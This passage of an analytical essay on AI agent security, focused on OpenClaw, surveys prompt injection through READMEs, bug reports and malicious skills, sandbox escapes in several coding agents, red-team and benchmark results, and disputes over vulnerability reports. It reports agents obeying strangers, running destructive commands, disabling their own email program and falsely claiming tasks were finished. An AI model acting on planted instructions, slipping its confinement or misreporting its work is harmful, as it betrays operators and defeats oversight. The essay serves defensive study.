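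The reply therefore refutes the claim that running strangers' code began with agents, but it doesn't remove the difference between a person reading a script and an agent reading one. A developer can print an install script before deciding whether to run it and, barring terminal bugs, printing only displays the text. If she asks an agent to inspect the script, the text enters the agent's context and can influence its next command. The attacker's text doesn't need to look like code, either. In the Cline case, the attack began with the title of a bug report.

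### Are people any harder to fool?

Casual readers easily miss planted instructions too. Kao and colleagues gave 15 people from a European university three READMEs each and asked them to mark sentences that needed clarifying, revising or removing. None of them identified the planted instructions as suspicious. They thought they were reviewing for clarity, so we can't tell from this study how they would have done in a security review.

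The same study also illustrates the critics' point. Fifteen people overlooked the instructions, but none of them sent anyone a file, because reading the instructions did not execute them. An agent that fails to recognise the danger may carry out the instructions.

People also follow harmful instructions. Meller examined a Twitter skill that was then the most downloaded on ClawHub, OpenClaw's public collection of skills. It listed a "required" component to install first, and the links led through a series of scripts to malware that steals passwords and keys from Macs. The instructions could deceive either an agent that runs commands or a person who pastes them into a terminal.

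A deceived employee is a better comparison for the model than a shell. Pirch and colleagues make a similar comparison when they say that an agent's security mechanisms should hold even if someone manipulates the model, just as an operating system should stay secure when a user falls for a phishing email. This comparison doesn't help a developer dismiss a vulnerability report. If a clerk pays a forged invoice, nobody dismisses the problem on the grounds that paying invoices is the clerk's job. Companies expect some clerks to be fooled, so they limit how much one clerk can pay out without a second signature, but an agent with all of its operator's account permissions has no such limit.

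### Do macros already mix data and code?

A Word document can contain macros, small programs that run inside Word. Criminals have long used them to spread malware, often by persuading the recipient to click a button that enables macros. This example is the best of the three replies because opening a document feels as harmless as reading a README, and because files that mix data with code are not new.

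Word, however, stores macros separately from the text and can display a document with its macros switched off. David C makes a similar point about other attacks. Cross-site scripting plants code in web pages that other people will load, and a buffer overflow writes more data into memory than the program has set aside for it. He traces both, like SQL injection, to software that treats data as instructions, and says that the remedies enforce the separation between the two. One of his examples is a feature of ARM processors that tags memory by purpose.

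A README mixes instructions with other information. "Run `npm test`" may be exactly what the agent needs to know, and an attacker's "run `scripts/sync.sh`" would have the same form. The operator can disable the agent's tools while it reads, but she can't give it the text without also exposing it to the instructions.

The table sorts conclusions that people might draw from calling an agent a shell.

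| Conclusion | Does the comparison support it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Without a sandbox, the agent's commands can do whatever the operator's account can do. | Yes | The operating system gives them the same permissions as commands the operator types. |
| "The agent ran a command" is not a useful bug report on its own. | Yes | Running commands is what both tools are for. A report has to show who caused the command and what they gained. |
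| A command that the operator types into the harness herself is her own. | Yes | She composed it, as she would in a terminal. |
| Each command that the model requests deserves the operator's trust. | No | The model composes it from a context that may include strangers' text. |
| Reading a file is safe as long as nobody runs it. | No | The file's text can influence the agent's next command. |
| An agent that handled a text safely once will do so again. | No | Its response can change with the model, the task and the rest of the context. |
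| The effect of a malicious text ends with the session. | No | The agent may save it in notes or a summary and load it again later. |
| Controlling who can log in or send messages controls who can influence commands. | No | Web pages, emails and repositories can carry instructions from people who never contact the agent. |

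## The case for confining an agent like an untrusted program

An operator can treat an agent as a program that may become hostile at any moment, and set limits that hold even if it does. She then doesn't need to decide whether the agent is more like a shell or a gullible clerk. Web browsers already work this way. A browser runs code from every site its user visits and confines all of it, so its developers don't have to work out which sites are trustworthy.

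For agents, this means assuming that the model will sooner or later output the command an attacker wants. So the limits have to come from something the model can't influence or reconfigure, such as the operating system. OpenClaw's maintainers make the same assumption but leave operators to set many of the limits. Pirch and colleagues argue that an agent should be secure by default, because ordinary users can't be expected to know what each setting does.

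NVIDIA's red team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, has practical reasons for distrusting the model. *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* describes the team's six months of tests on agents ranging from simple coding tools to always-on assistants. The defence the team met most often was a standing instruction to avoid risky behaviour, sometimes with a second model to judge the first one's inputs or outputs. Agents regularly cooperated when the testers said they were "debugging" or were "admin users", and one wrote and ran a program that gave the testers remote control of its machine. The post is useful testimony from experienced attackers, though NVIDIA makes software for confining agents. It doesn't give the number of agents tested or how often each attack worked, so we can't tell from it how common these weaknesses are.

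### Sixteen attacks on four agents

Pirch and colleagues measured the effect of confinement on four agents. They based the tests on their comparison of a harness with an operating system's kernel. A kernel keeps programs out of one another's memory, decides which files each may open, filters network traffic and protects its logs. They tested whether harnesses do the same for tools, skills and users.

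The researchers assume an attacker who can message the agent or supply something it consumes, such as a skill, a file or a web page. The attacker knows the agent's source code and default settings but has no direct access to the machine. They also exclude attacks on the agent's web management page and assume that pairing works.

Besides OpenClaw, the researchers tested IronClaw, a security-first reimplementation; Nanobot, which has a deliberately small core; and NemoClaw, NVIDIA's wrapper that runs OpenClaw in a container. Each agent ran in a virtual machine that they reset before every attack. A monitor in the machine's kernel recorded what the agent did, so they didn't have to rely on the agent's own account. They counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three tries. They mostly kept the default settings, but turned on Nanobot's sandbox, as its documentation recommends.

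The table shows how many attacks succeeded, out of those that applied to each agent.

| Aim of the attack | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slip in extra commands or code through a tool or skill | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Cross from one user or skill to another, or alter memory | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Reach the agent's code, settings, system prompt or secrets | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
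| Contact outside people or websites | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Tamper with logs or evade audits | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
| Total | 16 of 16 | 7 of 12 | 7 of 15 | 11 of 16 |

Sandboxing made the clearest difference. With its sandbox on, Nanobot stopped all five attacks on its code, settings, system prompt and secrets, while OpenClaw, which has no sandbox by default, stopped none. Incomplete limits helped less. IronClaw restricts the addresses its sandboxed tools can contact, but the researchers still got it to fetch a page of their choosing. None of the four agents stopped one user from extracting another user's secret or messaging a stranger through the agent's account.

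In 11 of the 16 attacks, the attacker was someone who could already message the agent. OpenClaw's maintainers expect everyone with that access to share the agent's authority, so under their trust model the product worked as intended in many of these attacks. OpenClaw's security audit, however, looked for one dangerous function call but recognised it in only one layout, which is a bug under any trust model.

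The choice of model also matters more than OpenClaw's score suggests. The researchers ran the main tests with Qwen 3.5, an open-weight model. When they repeated the same attacks on OpenClaw with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, only 5 of the 16 worked. On IronClaw, GPT-5.5 stopped one of the seven that had succeeded, and even then it read another user's secret as asked but blacked out the answer. A more careful model helps, but these refusals are poor grounds for removing the other limits, especially since the researchers didn't reword the attacks that failed on OpenClaw.

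Pirch and colleagues think developers could adopt some operating-system techniques almost unchanged, including sandboxes and network filters, but that others need redesigning. For example, a harness could give each tool a context containing only the data it needs. Skills could also declare their permissions in advance, as phone apps do, so that a weather skill never gets access to email.

Some of what agents do remains insecure by design because no widely adopted method separates instructions from data in a model's context. The researchers therefore suggest labelling outside text with its source and using ordinary code outside the model to check what the model requests after reading that text.

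### What each limit blocks

Suppose an agent follows instructions in a planted README and runs `scripts/sync.sh`, which looks for private keys and sends them to a stranger. Filters and approval prompts are meant to stop such a command before it starts, while confinement limits what it can do as it runs. In its earlier guidance, NVIDIA calls three such limits mandatory: controlling outgoing connections, blocking writes outside the project folder, and protecting configuration files wherever they are. NVIDIA wants the operating system to enforce these limits so that they also cover any program the command starts.

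**File limits** prevent lasting damage outside the project folder. Without them, the script could add a line to a file that runs whenever the operator opens a terminal, or replace her copy of Python with a malicious one. NVIDIA also recommends blocking reads outside the folder, which would keep the script from finding the keys.

**Configuration files** need protection even inside the project, since some of them contain commands. A hook, for example, is a command that the harness runs at a set moment, such as when the user submits a request, and hooks often run outside the sandbox. NVIDIA advises blocking agents from changing these files, even with the operator's approval, and having the operator edit them by hand. Developers can easily miss a case when protecting such files. OSV's *CVE-2026-25725* (2026), a vulnerability record, describes how Claude Code's Linux sandbox, before version 2.1.2,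 failed to protect a settings file that did not exist when the session started.

**Egress control** would stop the script from sending the keys to the stranger's server. In Claude Code's sandbox, commands can reach the internet only through a proxy, a relay program outside the sandbox that checks each address against a list, which starts empty. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) argues that file and network limits need each other. An agent with free network access could send out any keys it can read, and one with free file access could tamper with the system until it gained network access. NVIDIA's testers found that good egress control forced them to work through the agent, which made their attacks slower and less reliable.

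**A separate account or virtual machine** removes much of the agent's ambient authority at once. NVIDIA recommends running the editor and everything it starts under its own account where possible. Programs in a container share the host's kernel, so a kernel flaw can let them escape, whereas a virtual machine has its own kernel. If the operator also deletes the machine after each job, code and passwords don't accumulate there for a later attacker to find.

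**Secrets** are safest where the agent can't read them. Developers often put access tokens in environment variables to keep them off the disk, but an agent with a shell can print those variables. NVIDIA's testers also found tokens in code repositories and command histories. Even when egress controls stopped the testers from sending data out, they could often get an agent to reveal credentials in the chat. NVIDIA advises issuing a short-lived token with narrow permissions for each task and revoking it afterwards. On Linux and macOS, Anthropic also offers a way to hide tokens held in environment variables. The command receives only a placeholder, and the proxy inserts the real token into requests to approved sites.

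### What an operator gets by default

Claude Code has most of these controls, but its sandbox is off until the operator turns it on. The sandbox covers only shell commands, so the agent's file tools, hooks and local tool servers run outside it. Sandboxed commands can write to only a few folders, but they can still read most of the computer, including files that hold passwords. On native Windows, or if a required component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox unless the operator has told it not to. Because of these limits, Anthropic suggests running all of Claude Code in a container or virtual machine.

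The documentation also describes problems that might lead people to leave the sandbox off. Docker, a widely used program for running containers, doesn't work inside it. Most database drivers can't connect through its proxy, and on macOS some command-line tools fail when they check a site's security certificate. The operator can exempt such programs, but they then run with her full access. The sandbox does reduce interruptions. In Anthropic's own use, it cut approval prompts by 84%.

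Anthropic has become more cautious in its claims about the sandbox. In 2025 it claimed that "even a successful prompt injection is fully isolated". Its current documentation says the sandbox "reduces risk but is not a complete isolation boundary".

### Files that other programs trust

A sandbox limits a command while it runs, but the files the command writes remain afterwards, and programs outside the sandbox may use them. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) describes seven ways around the sandboxes or other limits of Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Google's Antigravity. In almost every case, the agent stayed within its limits and wrote something that a trusted program outside them later ran or loaded.

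Cursor's Python extension, for example, ran outside the agent's sandbox. Python projects often contain their own copy of the Python interpreter, and the extension would start that copy to get information about it. Because the agent could change files in the project, it could replace the interpreter with its own code, which the extension would then run outside the sandbox.

Cohen and colleagues sort their findings into four kinds of failure:

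- **Lists of forbidden actions:** Antigravity's sandbox on macOS allowed everything it didn't specifically forbid, and the list missed some features of the operating system.
- **Project settings that contain commands:** Cursor and Antigravity could run commands from files that the agent had written.
- **Commands approved by name:** Codex allowed a Git command that normally only displays information, without taking account of options that change what it does.
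- **Services outside the sandbox:** agents in Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI could reach Docker's background service, which had more access to the machine than they did.

Cohen and colleagues work for Pillar Security, which sells a product for monitoring such handoffs, but the vendors' responses support the technical findings. The Cursor and Codex problems have fixes, and OpenAI paid a bounty for the Git problem. Google accepted both Antigravity reports as valid but lowered their severity, reasoning that an attacker would need to deceive the user or have her trust a malicious repository. Developers routinely open other people's repositories, so this condition protects them less than it may appear to. According to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*, Google did not patch either problem. *The Race to Ship AI Tools Left Security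 Behind*, by a second team (Kalendarov, Zamir and Beber), examined Claude Code, GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI and reported recurring weaknesses of this kind.

Running the editor and its helpers in the same sandbox as the agent would close many of these routes, but not all, because developers usually ask for code in order to run it somewhere else. Cohen and colleagues suggest recording which files the agent wrote, so that other programs can treat them as less trusted.

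### Memory and settings the agent has to change

An agent's notes and instructions are also files that shape its later behaviour, but the operator can't forbid all changes to them, because an assistant that never updated its memory would forget everything it learned about her. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (Chen, Denis and colleagues, 2026) studies how well an operating system can protect these files after an attacker has gained control of the model's decisions.

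The researchers built a small agent modelled on OpenClaw and listed 23 kinds of attack on its memory, instructions and configuration, ranging from deleting a file to changing a few bytes. In 35 of the 55 attack runs they collected, planted content led the model to make the harmful change. In the other 20, the researchers made the change directly with the agent's permissions. They also recorded harmless runs of coding, research, system administration and everyday tasks, using 176 to train the detectors and 60 to count false alarms.

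One experiment tested five ways of protecting an agent's memory file against six ways of changing it. Making the file read-only blocked three of the six changes, and also making the administrator's account its owner blocked four. The remaining two replaced or deleted the file, which depends on the folder's permissions rather than the file's. Three stronger mechanisms blocked all six changes, but they also blocked an update that the operator had approved.

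Detection involved a similar trade-off. The table shows four of the nine methods they compared.

| Method | Basis for an alarm | Attack runs caught | False alarms in 60 harmless runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| STIDE | An unfamiliar sequence of requests to the operating system | 55 of 55 | 58 |
| AIDE | A file differs from its earlier state | 52 of 55 | 32 |
| Falco | A rule matches the program's activity | 43 of 55 | 21 |
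| CART | A decision tree trained on features of file writes | 15 of 23 | 3 |

CART applied only to the 23 attacks that involved a suitable write, so it caught barely a quarter of the full set. AIDE in effect detected updates rather than attacks, and its 32 false alarms were the 32 harmless runs in which the agent changed its own files.

A monitor can see certain features of an operation, such as the account, the file and the type of change. Chen and colleagues show formally that if an attack and a legitimate update match on everything the monitor can see, any rule that uses only this information must allow both or block both. A monitor that also knew the agent's current task might be able to tell them apart. The researchers propose having a trusted program handle memory updates as a separate step, but they haven't tested this.

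Backups worked better. Copies kept where the agent couldn't reach them were enough to restore the files after all eight attacks tested. When copies were kept under the agent's own account, the attack was able to destroy them too. Even with a safe backup, someone has to choose a date from before the attack to restore to, and restoring discards any useful notes the agent has made since then.

### Permitted access put to bad use

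Some jobs require access that is dangerous in itself. An agent that manages a company's servers on Amazon's cloud needs a key that can change those servers, and egress control has to let it reach Amazon. As Gasperowicz writes, "The filesystem isn't the thing with authority. The AWS access key is." If a planted instruction leads the agent to delete a server, the request goes from the right program to a permitted address with a valid key.

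Hiding the key behind a placeholder prevents theft, but the agent can still use the key. An agent can also leak data through a permitted site, a risk Anthropic warns about when the allowed domain is as broad as github.com.

The remedy is to check what each request would do, as well as where it goes. In the web version of Claude Code, which runs on Anthropic's machines, Git requests pass through a proxy that holds the real GitHub credentials. The agent gets a limited credential, and the proxy checks, for example, that the agent pushes only to the branch chosen for the session. This is close to Hardy's capability, since the credential is tied to a particular use. A hijacked agent could still damage that branch, but it couldn't use the credential to alter the others.

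### Narrow tools in place of a shell

Gasperowicz would extend this approach to everything an agent does in live systems. Instead of a shell and a cloud key, the agent would get a set of functions, each covering one service and offering a few actions such as create, update, delete and check status. Each function is "typed", meaning that it accepts only certain kinds of input, and holds its own credential, which the model never sees. Someone who hijacks the agent's use of the database function can do only what that function can do to that database. Gasperowicz's company, Monk, sells such tools, but Pirch and colleagues also want privileged actions to go through narrow interfaces, and NVIDIA advises developers to avoid command-line tools wherever possible.

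Replacing the shell with narrow tools makes an agent less flexible. NVIDIA observes that developers include a shell because it handles a wide range of tasks without a separate tool for each. With narrow tools, somebody has to foresee each kind of task and write a function for it. That may be reasonable for an agent that deploys software or answers questions about orders, but it is harder for one that has to investigate unfamiliar problems. None of these sources measures how much less useful work an agent does without a shell.

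Limiting a coding agent to a few tools may not stop it from running arbitrary code. An agent fixing `auth.ts` could manage with three tools, one to read files, one to edit them and one to run the tests. The test tool runs whatever code the test files contain, and the agent can edit those files, so an attacker who influences the agent could use it to run anything. NVIDIA makes the same point about `pytest`, a program that runs Python tests. Removing the test tool would make the agent safer, but the agent couldn't check its own work.

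A coding agent therefore needs a sandbox whether or not it has a shell. Gasperowicz accepts a shell if the machine is disposable, the credentials expire soon or a person is watching. An operator could combine the two approaches by giving the agent a shell in a temporary virtual machine that holds no lasting secrets, and giving it narrow tools for any service outside that machine. The operator would still have to decide which of those tools may delete things.

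## How many vulnerability reports misread the design

Between 10 January and 30 April 2026, OpenClaw's maintainers rejected 57% of the vulnerability reports they received. This is weak evidence that most critics mistake a deliberate design for a defect. The figure includes reports rejected for any reason and excludes criticism that nobody filed with the project, and the maintainers were judging their own product.

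### The maintainers' own figures

A security advisory is a vulnerability report filed with a project, whose maintainers can publish or close it. Steinberger gives GitHub's totals for the project in his post on OpenClaw's site. The shares and the last column in this table are calculated from those totals.

| | All reports | Rated critical | All other ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filed | 1,309 | 109 | 1,200 |
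| Published | 535 (41%) | 14 (13%) | 521 (43%) |
| Closed as invalid | 746 (57%) | 95 (87%) | 651 (54%) |
| Neither | 28 (2%) | 0 | 28 (2%) |

The maintainers closed 87% of the critical reports but only 54% of the rest. Steinberger attributes this to reporters' incentive to exaggerate. He thinks the security industry rewards people for disclosing flaws rather than repairing them, and that a published flaw in such a closely watched project is a "career trophy".

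Some of the gap may come from how reports are rated. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, note that OpenClaw's maintainers and GitHub's reviewers assign the severity of published advisories. If a rejected report keeps the rating its author chose, but the maintainers can lower the rating of an accepted one before publishing it, some valid reports will no longer be counted as critical. The 87% would then overstate how often reports submitted as critical are wrong. Steinberger doesn't mention how often the maintainers changed a rating.

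He doesn't break down the 746 rejections by reason either. A report can be invalid without misreading the design, for example because it describes code the project doesn't contain or a flaw nobody can reproduce. All four false reports he paraphrases misread the design, which suggests such reports were common, but he chose them because they were "wonderfully dumb", so they may not be typical. Misreadings could account for nearly all of the 746 or for a minority.

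### Reports written by machines

Many of the reports seem to have come from AI agents. In *State of the Claw*, a talk he gave when the project was five months old, Steinberger put the total at 1,142, or about 16.6 a day. He said the maintainers still had to read such reports carefully because they couldn't trust automated systems to settle every case. The maintainers of curl had faced a similar flood and stopped paying for bug reports in January.

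Even a good scanner can be wrong most of the time. Zhang and colleagues wrote scanning rules specifically for agents like OpenClaw and tested them on 217 published advisories that they hadn't used to write the rules. Depending on the scanning program, the rules pointed to a file involved in the eventual fix for 67% or 75% of the advisories. But when the researchers scanned the current version of OpenClaw and checked 50 of the findings by hand, only six were real. Nobody had submitted these findings to the project, so we can't use them to judge how many of its 746 rejections were correct. But someone who filed a scanner's output unchecked could easily flood a project with false reports.

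Automation can also find real flaws. Fort, in *AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures*, reports that his company's AI system found 15 of the 73 vulnerabilities that OpenClaw had published by mid-February. One was rated critical and nine were rated high. AISLE sells this kind of scanning, and Fort doesn't say how many of its reports the maintainers rejected, so we can't work out its error rate. Still, the maintainers accepted those 15, so machine authorship is a poor reason to dismiss a report.

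The 57% rejection rate is an even weaker reason to dismiss published criticism. One person with a scanner can file dozens of advisories, and each counts as much in the total as one that took a month of careful work. Pirch and colleagues published their methods and their results for all sixteen attacks, so readers can check whether the team misunderstood OpenClaw instead of guessing from the rejection rate.

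### Two independent counts

In *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) of York University in Canada made a count that didn't rely on the maintainers' verdicts. They collected 358 issues with a security label from OpenClaw's public bug tracker. Two annotators assessed each issue independently, and a third person settled disagreements. The team kept 180, about half, as concrete security concerns. Of these, 43 were still open and 137 were closed, but maintainers also close issues they have fixed, so a closed issue was not necessarily rejected.

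York's 50% is not directly comparable with the 41% of advisories that the maintainers published, because the two groups applied different tests. York's annotators asked whether an issue described a concrete weakness. They did not confirm that an attacker could exploit it, and an issue could pass even if the maintainers had intended the behaviour. A detailed complaint that OpenClaw runs commands outside a sandbox could therefore count as a concern at York and as a misreading in the maintainers' list. A vague report of a serious flaw might also fail York's test.

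Akhond and colleagues also searched more than 25,000 Reddit posts about OpenClaw and kept 162 that described security concerns. They sorted the problems in these posts and the 180 issues using a standard catalogue of software weaknesses, and a single report could contain several. Of the 521 weaknesses they recorded, 35% concerned access, 18% data exposure, 17% injection and 12% unsafe execution. The researchers caution that these public reports are not a representative sample of what goes wrong, since companies may keep their problems private and some failures go unnoticed.

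*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) examines 470 advisories from 31 January to 15 April and sorts them by the part of the software at fault.

| Part of OpenClaw | Advisories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Connections to the Gateway | 121 | 26% |
| Links to chat services | 119 | 25% |
| Rules about which commands may run | 77 | 16% |
| Tools that carry out the model's requests | 69 | 15% |
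| The sandbox | 39 | 8% |
| Plugins and skills | 28 | 6% |
| Text in the model's context | 11 | 2% |
| Everything else | 6 | 1% |

In his talk, Steinberger said there were roughly 469 published advisories. Suwansathit and colleagues counted 470, so they probably studied only published advisories, with few or no rejected ones. If so, we can't use their count to estimate what share of reports misread the design, but it is better evidence about the flaws that the maintainers accepted as real. Just over half of those flaws were in the two parts through which people and other programs reach the agent. The maintainers put deciding who may talk to the agent first in their order of work, so by their standards these flaws are in the most important place.

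The table has only 11 advisories about text in the model's context, partly because the maintainers usually close reports that consist only of prompt injection. The low number therefore isn't evidence that such attacks are rare or harmless, and it doesn't count against critics who consider planted text the main danger.

Criticisms of OpenClaw come in at least three kinds. Some are based on a misreading of the design, some point out where the software fails to do what its developers promised, and some are about what the developers should have promised. Counting reports only as accepted or rejected doesn't separate these three kinds.

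### Misreadings of the design

The plainest misreading is to report that an agent allows remote code execution because it runs commands. Steinberger gives another example: "if I already have the token I can do bad things." The token is a password for the Gateway, and OpenClaw's trust model treats whoever holds it as the operator, so the report describes what an operator is already allowed to do. His list also includes "Plugins execute code", but plugins are meant to run code.

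A report like the one about the token becomes serious if it explains how a stranger could get hold of the token. Suwansathit and colleagues give an example that they pieced together from three flaws, which the maintainers have since fixed:

1. The agent's tools accepted any address for the Gateway, so someone who influenced the model's request could substitute the address of their own server.
2. The software sent its token to that server when it connected.
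3. A person with the token could log in as the operator and change the list of approved commands, which allowed commands of their choice to run.

This really is remote code execution, because an outsider gains power that only the operator should have. A report of only the last step would look much like the one Steinberger mocks. Each of the three flaws was rated moderate or high on its own, and the most serious consequence appears only when someone combines them. Maintainers who assess fifteen reports a day, one at a time, could miss such a combination without being careless or biased.

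### Broken promises

Other reports show where OpenClaw fails to enforce its own trust model. OpenClaw lets an operator list the people who may give an agent orders. Nextcloud Talk, a chat service, gives each user a permanent ID and a display name that the user can change, and OpenClaw accepted a sender if either one matched the list. If an operator had listed "alice", another user could change his display name to "alice" and give the agent orders.

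OpenClaw had a similar problem with Telegram, where a person can give up a username and someone else can claim it. The project had an automated test to confirm that people could get in by username, and the maintainers reversed its expected result when they fixed the flaw. In a February snapshot of the advisories, 13 of the 35 that concerned chat services came from confusing a name with an identity. Suwansathit and colleagues blame the project's structure, since each chat service had its own code for recognising senders and nobody had written a shared check.

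The critical flaw AISLE found was also in a list of permitted people, this time for phone calls. OpenClaw's voice-call extension accepted callers who had no caller ID, so an anonymous caller could reach the agent and its tools. This was clearly not intended behaviour, and the maintainers fixed it.

A flaw in the sandbox is harder to classify. OpenClaw passed the operator's sandbox settings to Docker without checking them, and some settings would have let the program inside the sandbox control Docker, and through it the whole machine. An attacker first had to change the settings, perhaps through a malicious plugin or an agent that could edit its own configuration. The maintainers regard anyone who can change the configuration as a trusted operator, so they could have closed this report as a misreading, but they added 691 lines of code, including a new module that rejects dangerous settings.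 I would count this as a broken promise, because a sandbox doesn't confine a program that can switch it off, but a strict reader of the trust model could disagree.

### Disputes over what to promise

Some critics understand the design and think it is wrong. One Reddit post in the York study complained of a Gateway open to outsiders, a disabled sandbox, passwords stored as plain text and poor records of what the agent had done. The maintainers can answer that operators are free to turn the sandbox on and should not expose the Gateway, but the critic can reply that people shouldn't have to do so much work to be safe. Pointing to the documentation won't resolve this disagreement, because neither side has misunderstood the software.

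OpenClaw's design assumes that the operator keeps the Gateway on one machine or a private network, admits only people she trusts, and chooses what the agent may access. The defaults would be easier to defend if nearly everyone did this, so it would help to know how people run OpenClaw.

Counts of exposed installations suggest that many people don't keep them off the public internet. Fort cites security researchers who found more than 42,000 OpenClaw installations on the public internet and judged 93% of them vulnerable because of their default configuration. A Reddit post in the York study, which uses the product's earlier name, Clawdbot, mentions more than 900 exposed Gateways that were leaking keys and chats. Both figures are second-hand. Neither comes with the total number of installations, so we can't tell what share of users they represent.

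The 93% figure is also hard to interpret because the defaults have changed. According to Fort, the project stopped letting people in by default in January 2026 and began requiring them to pair first, so scans from early 2026 may have included many copies of older versions. A Gateway on the internet may still require a password, and scanners differ in whether they check for one. The attack in one alarming report of remote code execution required the operator to expose the Gateway's token, which Steinberger says goes against the recommended setup.

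Even with these doubts, tens of thousands of exposed installations would be too many to blame on a few careless users. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *ASTELD*, argue that OpenClaw spread widely because people without technical training could install it and use it through familiar chat apps. They trace its most serious vulnerabilities to the same choices that made it easy to use: the chat interface, the deep access to the computer and a marketplace where anyone could publish skills. OpenClaw's design requires these untrained users to decide which folders, accounts and networks an agent should reach, a job companies give to trained administrators.

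The marketplace is a good example of the problem. OpenClaw adds an installed skill's instructions to the model's context, on the assumption that the operator chose the skill and agrees with what it asks for. But an audit by Koi Security, which Li, Shu and colleagues cite, found that 341 of the 2,857 skills then on ClawHub, about 12%, were malicious. One that Suwansathit and colleagues describe posed as a source of financial data and, like the Twitter skill that Meller examined, required a download that was malware. The attacker didn't have to get past any of OpenClaw's checks, because OpenClaw treated the skill's text as the operator's own instructions.

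OpenClaw's trust model implies that the operator who installed that skill is responsible. I find this hard to accept when the project runs the marketplace and users have no easy way to tell a good skill from a bad one. The project has since taken on some of the screening itself. Steinberger reports that the team closed more than 700 moderation issues on ClawHub in one month. About 460 of them were appeals from authors whose skills the project's automated check had wrongly marked as suspicious.

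OpenClaw's maintainers also protect some people who share a Gateway, although the documentation still calls for separate ones. Steinberger writes that most of the project's recent security work addresses threats that arise when several people use one installation, which most users never face. He did this work, sacrificing some features, because companies now run OpenClaw in production.

### The *Agents of Chaos* experiment

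*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) is the best-known study of shared use and the one Steinberger criticises most sharply. The study set up six OpenClaw agents, each on its own virtual machine with persistent storage, an email account and access to Discord. Four of the agents used Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each had an owner who configured it and could change its permissions. Over two weeks, twenty researchers talked to the agents, and many tried to trick or break them.

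The team describes eleven failures. Agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, revealed sensitive information and ran destructive commands, and the researchers also found ways to impersonate an owner. One agent tried to keep a secret it had received by email. It had no tool for deleting emails, so it disabled its whole email program without properly checking that the secret was gone. In several other cases, an agent reported finishing a task when the state of the machine showed that it hadn't.

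Some attacks failed. One agent refused to help forge an email, for example, and others resisted manipulation. The researchers were looking for single examples of each kind of failure, so their results show that these failures can happen in a realistic setting, but not how often.

Steinberger complains that the team ran OpenClaw "in sudo mode with disabled guardrails, broad shell access and no sandboxing" and then presented the results as what users get by default. (`sudo` lets a user run commands with an administrator's powers.) He says the paper has since added a short acknowledgment that the guardrails were off. The February version already disclosed much of the setup. Shapira and colleagues wrote that the agents had unrestricted shell access, `sudo` in some cases, no limits on their tools and permission to rewrite their own instructions. They listed these among their own choices for the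 project, separately from OpenClaw's default features.

His objection is weaker than it sounds, because broad shell access without OpenClaw's sandbox is close to the documented default for a personal assistant. The experiment was also safer than normal use in one respect. The agents' commands ran freely, but inside virtual machines that kept them away from the personal files and passwords an ordinary installation can reach. His complaint about administrator powers is fairer, but only some of the agents had them.

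Steinberger has a stronger case about sharing. The researchers divided people into owners and non-owners, but under OpenClaw's trust model everyone who can message an agent shares its authority. When an agent obeyed a non-owner, it behaved as the maintainers say it will. Reporting that finding as a hidden flaw in OpenClaw's login system would misread the design.

Shapira and colleagues instead wanted to find out what happens when agents live among many people with different claims on them. The answer matters to anyone thinking of adding an OpenClaw agent to a company's chat, and it supports Steinberger's own advice to give each group a separate agent with separate passwords and to turn on sandboxing. The false reports of finished work are a separate problem, because an agent could mislead a single trusted owner in the same way, and neither a sandbox nor a stricter list of permitted people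 would prevent it.

### A rejection that Cursor reversed

Developers can also reject a report and later decide that they were wrong. Cursor's agent runs many commands without asking for approval because a sandbox is meant to limit the damage. In *DuneSlide*, Ravia (2026) describes two flaws his team at Cato AI Labs found in this arrangement. In both, text planted in material the agent read could lead it to write files outside its permitted area and disable the sandbox.

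Ravia's team reported the flaws on 19 February 2026. Four days later, Cursor rejected the reports, saying its threat model didn't cover the misuse of MCP servers, even standard ones such as the official connection to Linear, a service for tracking work. On 26 February, the team went directly to Cursor's security staff, who reopened both reports. Cursor fixed both flaws in version 3.0, released on 2 April. The flaws entered the public vulnerability database in June, with a severity score of 9.8 out of 10.

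Cursor's first answer addressed where the attacker's text came from, but the flaws were in the sandbox. Ravia points out that the text could also have come from a web search, which an exclusion for MCP servers wouldn't cover. A reviewer who had asked which limit the attacker got past, and whether Cursor had promised to enforce it, would probably have accepted the reports the first time. A threat model can reasonably exclude some sources of attack, but those exclusions don't justify dismissing a failure in a defence meant to contain attacks from any source.

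This is the discoverers' account, and Cato sells security products. We can't estimate from one reversal how often developers reject valid reports. But it shows that a report closed as invalid may later be accepted if the reporter is persistent and knows whom to contact. Many reporters would have given up after the first refusal, and their reports would still count as invalid.

OpenClaw could ask outside reviewers to reread a random sample of its 746 rejected reports to estimate how many were rejected by mistake. A sample of 100 would give the share of wrong decisions to within about ten percentage points. The reviewers could also record why each report failed, which would give a usable estimate of how many were based on a misreading of the design.

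## Whether prompt injection alone is a vulnerability

Agent developers and their critics disagree most sharply over reports in which a researcher plants text in a web page or a bug report, the model follows it, and the harness carries out an action that the operator's settings already allow. OpenClaw's maintainers close such reports unless the attack also gets past a policy, a login or a sandbox. Many critics think the harm to the user is enough to make the behavior a vulnerability.

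### Why developers exclude it

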